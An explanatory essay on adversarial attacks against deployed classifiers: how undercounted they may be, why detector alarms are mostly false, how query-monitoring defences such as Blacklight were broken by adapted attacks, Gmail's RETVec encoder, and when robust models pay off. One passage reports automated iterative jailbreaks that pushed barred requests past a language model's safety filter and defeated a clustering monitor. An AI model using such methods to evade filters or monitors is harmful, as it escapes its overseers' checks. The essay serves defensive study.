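Suppose there are 1,000 such attacks in a year. If defenders notice 1% of them, identify the method in a tenth of those, and disclose a tenth of those cases, then $r$ is 0.0001 and the record would be empty about 90% of the time. If they notice half, identify the method in half of those, and disclose a fifth of those cases, the record would contain about 50 attacks, and an empty record would be almost impossible.

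These rates are invented, but the evidence suggests that the real ones are low. None of the 21 interviewees monitored for attacks. A successful evasion often produces no alert, because the model has labelled the input harmless. An analyst who finds a misleading input may not be able to tell whether its maker calculated the change or guessed. A company that identifies an attack has commercial reasons not to disclose it. Security scans had also left out the flaw in Ray during a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature.

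The lack of recorded cases is therefore good evidence that obvious calculated attacks are not happening in large numbers, but it does little to rule out a modest number of quiet ones. Apruzzese and colleagues largely accept this. They call proving that no attacker uses gradients a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to provide, and add that attackers may in fact use them. Later papers have sometimes repeated that there is no evidence of gradient attacks without looking for any themselves. For example, elShehaby and Matrawy wrote this about intrusion detectors in May 2026, saying there was no concrete evidence, but they were citing Apruzzese and colleagues rather than reporting a new search.

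The easiest attack also depends on the circumstances. When a model is public, following its gradient may well take less work than guessing. Gmail's file-type model was public, so an attacker could calculate changes without querying Google. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a criminal might instead try random changes and keep the best, but in their own attack the gradient was effective at finding the bytes that mattered, and testing more candidates at each step brought limited gains.

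This counts against the paper's title but fits its economic premise, under which attackers would use calculated attacks wherever those are cheaper. Of Grosse and colleagues' respondents, 7.7% said their model was publicly available. Labour costs may also be falling, as Google expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. If companies block the old tricks, attackers will have more reason to try other methods, so their behaviour in 2022 is an uncertain guide to what they would do against better defences.

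Companies could do more to find out whether attacks are absent or only undetected. For example, they could examine malicious inputs that the model confidently passed but that were discovered another way, such as through a victim's complaint. Such cases are missing from the 9,000 phishing pages, which were ones the model was uncertain about. Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples, which would help analysts recognise calculated changes.

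Another approach is to test the monitoring. Suppose a company secretly adds to its own traffic 200 harmless test inputs containing calculated changes, and its analysts identify 10, or 5%. If they then find no real attacks in a year, there could still have been about 60. If they had identified 180 of the test inputs, they would have had only a 1% chance of missing both of two real attacks. Such tests would let the company estimate how many attacks it could have missed, though the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the test inputs resemble real attacks.

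The difference matters for deciding whether to pay for a defence. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model that every attack fools with a robust one that handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth having as long as its loss of accuracy is less than

$$z = A\,p,$$

where $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy and $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the company should accept a loss of up to 0.95 percentage points. If it noticed only a tenth of the attacks and took that for the true rate, it would reject any loss above 0.095 points. Where a successful attack costs far more than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues note it can in lending, undercounting attacks becomes a correspondingly more expensive error.

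## Defences in operation: what they achieve and what they cost

A company that pays for a defence may want to remove a weakness altogether, or only to make exploiting it so expensive that attackers give up or try something else. The company needs different evidence to judge whether a defence achieves each aim.

To show that a weakness is gone, the defender needs a certificate or, failing that, a record of withstanding strong adaptive attacks, and a single successful attack is enough to refute the claim.

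One successful attack doesn't refute a claim that a defence makes attacks harder. Testing that claim requires comparing the money, queries, accounts or working hours that an attacker who knows about the defence needs per success, with and without it. Google's keyed preprocessing in Gmail is a defence of this kind, since an attacker who changes enough bytes can still defeat it.

The benefit also depends on the attacker's alternatives. Suppose a defence raises the cost of fooling a model from $20 to $1,500, but a stolen password that achieves the same thing costs $100. The attacker's cost has risen only to $100, so a defence that raised the cost of fooling the model to $100 would have done as much good. The defender therefore needs to know what attackers did next. If spammers switch to another trick and just as much spam arrives, users are no better off, even though the defence stopped the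 original attack. Attackers can also spread the cost over many victims by reusing an attack. A $1,500 adversarial file that works on 1,000 victims costs only $1.50 per victim.

### Why most alarms are false

Many defences are detectors that flag suspicious inputs. Suppose a service receives 10 million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless inputs. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

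$$\frac{90}{90 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%.$$

A balanced test set hides this problem. On 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and one false alarm, for an overall accuracy of about 95%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. In the paper's example, catching every attack would add only ten true alarms a day, and 99% of alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless inputs.

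Experiments often have far higher false-alarm rates. The 2025 contest for Android malware detectors allowed them to flag 1% of harmless apps, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day at this volume. An audio language model asked to check its own answers for injections wrongly flagged 4% of normal cases, which would mean 400,000 a day.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the response. Spending five minutes on each of the 10,090 alarms would occupy about 105 staff full time. Automatically blocking the flagged inputs may be tolerable if a legitimate user only has to try again, but not if the user loses an account.

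A slower second check can reduce the alarms to a manageable number. If it passes on 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, staff receive 81 real attacks and 100 false alarms a day. This assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Watching for repeated queries

An attacker who can only query a model often has to send it thousands of slightly different versions of one input. Each may look harmless, but the series is distinctive. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that a service keep a history of each account's queries and look for such series. The system converted each image into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for similar-looking images. It compared each new image with the 50 most similar ones in the account's history, and the service would close the account if the average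 difference was too small.

The tests used the small photographs of CIFAR-10. An attack counted as successful if a limited change to an image made the classifier give a wrong label that the attacker had chosen. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but they set off an average of 288 and 6,377 alarms respectively. The best attack designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, using about 13,400 queries and setting off 97 alarms. An attacker would therefore need about 97 accounts to produce one adversarial image.

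Chen and colleagues also estimated the financial effect of this defence. Google's image-recognition service then charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so their best attack would have cost about $20 without the defence. If the system stored each account's last 10,000 queries, avoiding detection on a single account would cost about $1,500. If it stored queries for 100 hours instead, the attack would take over a year. Storing the history would cost the service at most 14 cents per user per month.

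Few defences have such direct evidence that they raise an attacker's costs, but the $1,500 applies only to an attacker who uses one account. Opening 97 accounts would be cheaper if each cost less than about $15. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, point out that fake accounts cost attackers very little, so banning accounts one at a time offers little protection.

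A service can make accounts more expensive by requiring a payment card or phone number. It can also limit the rate of queries, though the limit has to be strict to be effective. Google's service allowed 1,800 queries a minute per user, so one user could send 13,400 in under eight minutes.

Monitoring also raises false alarms. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order. If each query independently carried that risk, a customer who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm and losing the account. The researchers acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate.

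Real customers may also send runs of similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which a monitor could mistake for an attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that stateful defences act when the similarity between two queries exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more of these customers.

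To stop attackers from evading detection by opening new accounts, later systems compared each query with those from every account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reduced each image to a compact fingerprint and rejected any query whose fingerprint was too close to an earlier one. The attacks tested usually needed thousands of queries, but Blacklight detected most of them within the first two to six. None succeeded when it rejected every query it detected. Blacklight also held up well in tests of countermeasures that an informed attacker might use.

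Those countermeasures were too weak a test. Feng and colleagues adapted six existing attacks to Blacklight and three similar defences, exploiting the fact that each rejection reveals something about what the defence counts as similar. The best adapted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four defences, including the strongest, where the success rate had been close to zero. As before, success meant causing an error with a limited change to the image.

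In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for language models that monitors groups of similar queries. They ran two automated attacks that made thousands of attempts to get barred requests past a safety filter. The defence cut the attacks' success rates from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to this defence succeeded up to 100% of the time.

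Query monitoring has therefore not removed the weakness, though it may still stop attackers who use ready-made tools. To judge its value against attackers who adapt their methods, a company would need to know how much extra work adapting takes, which a success rate doesn't measure.

Monitoring cannot detect a transfer attack that sends the target only the finished input. Chen and colleagues suggested adding adversarial training against such attacks. In one test, adversarial training cut the classifier's error rate under a simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised its error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

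### A robust text encoder in Gmail

Before a neural network can classify an email, an encoder must turn the text into numbers. Many encoders split text into familiar words or pieces of words, so deliberate misspellings can disrupt them. Google's RETVec encodes the characters of each word directly, then passes them through a small network that Google trained to give a misspelled word nearly the same numbers as the correct one.

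Google (2023) reported that replacing the previous encoder in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec improved spam detection by 38%, reduced false alarms by 19.4%, and cut the model's use of Google's specialised AI chips by 83%. Defences usually reduce accuracy or require more computing power, but this change improved accuracy and required less computing power.

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same 38% as the share of previously missed spam that the new model caught. With the classifier allowed to flag 0.80% of legitimate mail, the share of all spam it detected rose by only about 0.51 percentage points. The old model must therefore have missed about 1.3% of spam, and the new one about 0.8%.

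Neither source shows how much of the gain came from resisting attacks. Bursztein and colleagues changed only the encoder in their Gmail experiment, so no other change to the model explains the gain. But RETVec is also better at ordinary text, particularly multilingual text. With one common type of network, its average accuracy on four unattacked datasets was 89.4%, compared with 84.5% for SentencePiece, the encoder it replaced in the Gmail experiment. Some of the extra spam it caught may have contained no spelling tricks. To find out, Google could compare the two encoders on spam with and without such tricks, then repeat the comparison once spammers had had time to respond.

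A laboratory test isolates robustness better. It applied three published attacks that alter characters to 1,000 news items that a classifier had to sort by topic. On average, the attacks overturned 44.8% of the classifier's correct answers when it used RETVec and 71.3% when it used SentencePiece. Without RETVec's small network, which was trained on misspellings, the rate was 45.6%, so most of the protection seems to have come from encoding characters directly.

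Google's newer *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model for Gmail, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that blocks 20% more spam than before. Users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Gmail introduced several new features in that time, so the fall cannot be credited to any one of them. Criminals may also have sent fewer scams, or users may have reported a smaller share of them.

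### Managing the risk by design

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies do not yet need a robust model, partly because one can cost more than the attacks it prevents.

Suppose a service receives 10 million inputs a day, 100 of which are attacks. Its ordinary model is 95% accurate on normal inputs but is fooled by every attack, while a robust model is 94% accurate on both. Switching to the robust model would prevent 94 successful attacks a day but cause about 100,000 more errors on normal inputs. The switch would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

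Training adds to the bill. Raff and colleagues say that making a model robust can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. If all errors cost the same, a robust model is worth having only when the cost of an error exceeds

$$\frac{D}{A\,p - z},$$

where $D$ is the extra training cost per prediction, $A$ the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost. Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million and the model makes 100 million predictions, so that $D$ is one cent. With 95% accuracy, 1% attacks and a loss of half a percentage point, an error would have to cost more than about $2.22.

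Raff and colleagues recommend several cheaper measures against evasion. A company can require a payment card or other identification before it accepts inputs, or add hand-written rules that are hard to get around. It can also retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people carefully check a random sample of the model's answers, which puts an upper limit on how common undetected attacks could be.

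Raff and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight well-known cases, some of which involved stolen models or data rather than evasion. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's facial recognition check, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggested that the office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key. For the antivirus product Cylance, however, they considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could obtain the software and study it.

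The argument is strongest where the company controls who can use the model, and weaker for an email filter, which has to accept messages from strangers.

Some of the recommended measures may also protect less than they appear to. Monthly retraining, for example, barely reduced the success of attacks on Android malware detectors when attackers could keep trying. Random checks can miss rare attacks. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, staff would have to check about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

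Raff and colleagues' risk ratings rest partly on their judgement. They call white-box evasion impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier option, such as altering a medical record instead of a scan. That reasoning fails when a company publishes its model, as Google did with Magika. They also chose their case studies from public reports and did not test their suggested remedies on the systems concerned.

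The paper's position is less sweeping than its title. Raff and colleagues advise governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other firms' products to assess the risk and make their most exposed models robust. They expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as ordinary security improves, so they want other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

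### More defence research or better adoption

If companies can manage much of the risk with existing measures, researchers might do more good by getting those measures adopted than by inventing new ones. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) considers this view but also argues that the field rewards defence research too little.

Among the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, Zhang counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The imbalance was greater at security conferences and journals (189 attack papers and 90 defence papers) than at AI ones (332 and 297). Zhang argues that this is because an attack paper needs to show only one failure, while reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks without making the model much worse. Companies also have little reason to publish the defences they use, so the literature may understate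 how many exist.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.1, while leaving out one on certified robustness raises it to 1.9. Eleven of the 16 reviews cited more attack than defence papers, but many covered privacy or model theft rather than evasion. The count is therefore weak evidence of a shortage of defences against adversarial examples.

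The case for focusing on adoption is that many defences already exist but are slow, expensive or hard to fit into a working product, and practitioners' wish for ready-made tools supports this view. Zhang accepts that adoption may be the main obstacle in some areas, but argues that defences kept inside companies do not add to the field's shared knowledge of what works. Zhang therefore favours supporting engineering and maintenance as well as research, but does not propose specific incentives.

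More papers would not help much if their tests were poor. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten common pitfalls in security research that uses machine learning and finds them widespread even in papers at top conferences.

Whether research or adoption is the bigger obstacle depends on how many defences have survived strong adaptive tests and still go unused. The four query-monitoring systems that Feng and colleagues broke did not survive such tests, so installing them sooner would not have removed the weakness. The case for adoption is stronger for RETVec, which Google has released for anyone to use. Character attacks still often beat it, but a company might gain enough from better accuracy and lower computing costs to justify adopting it.
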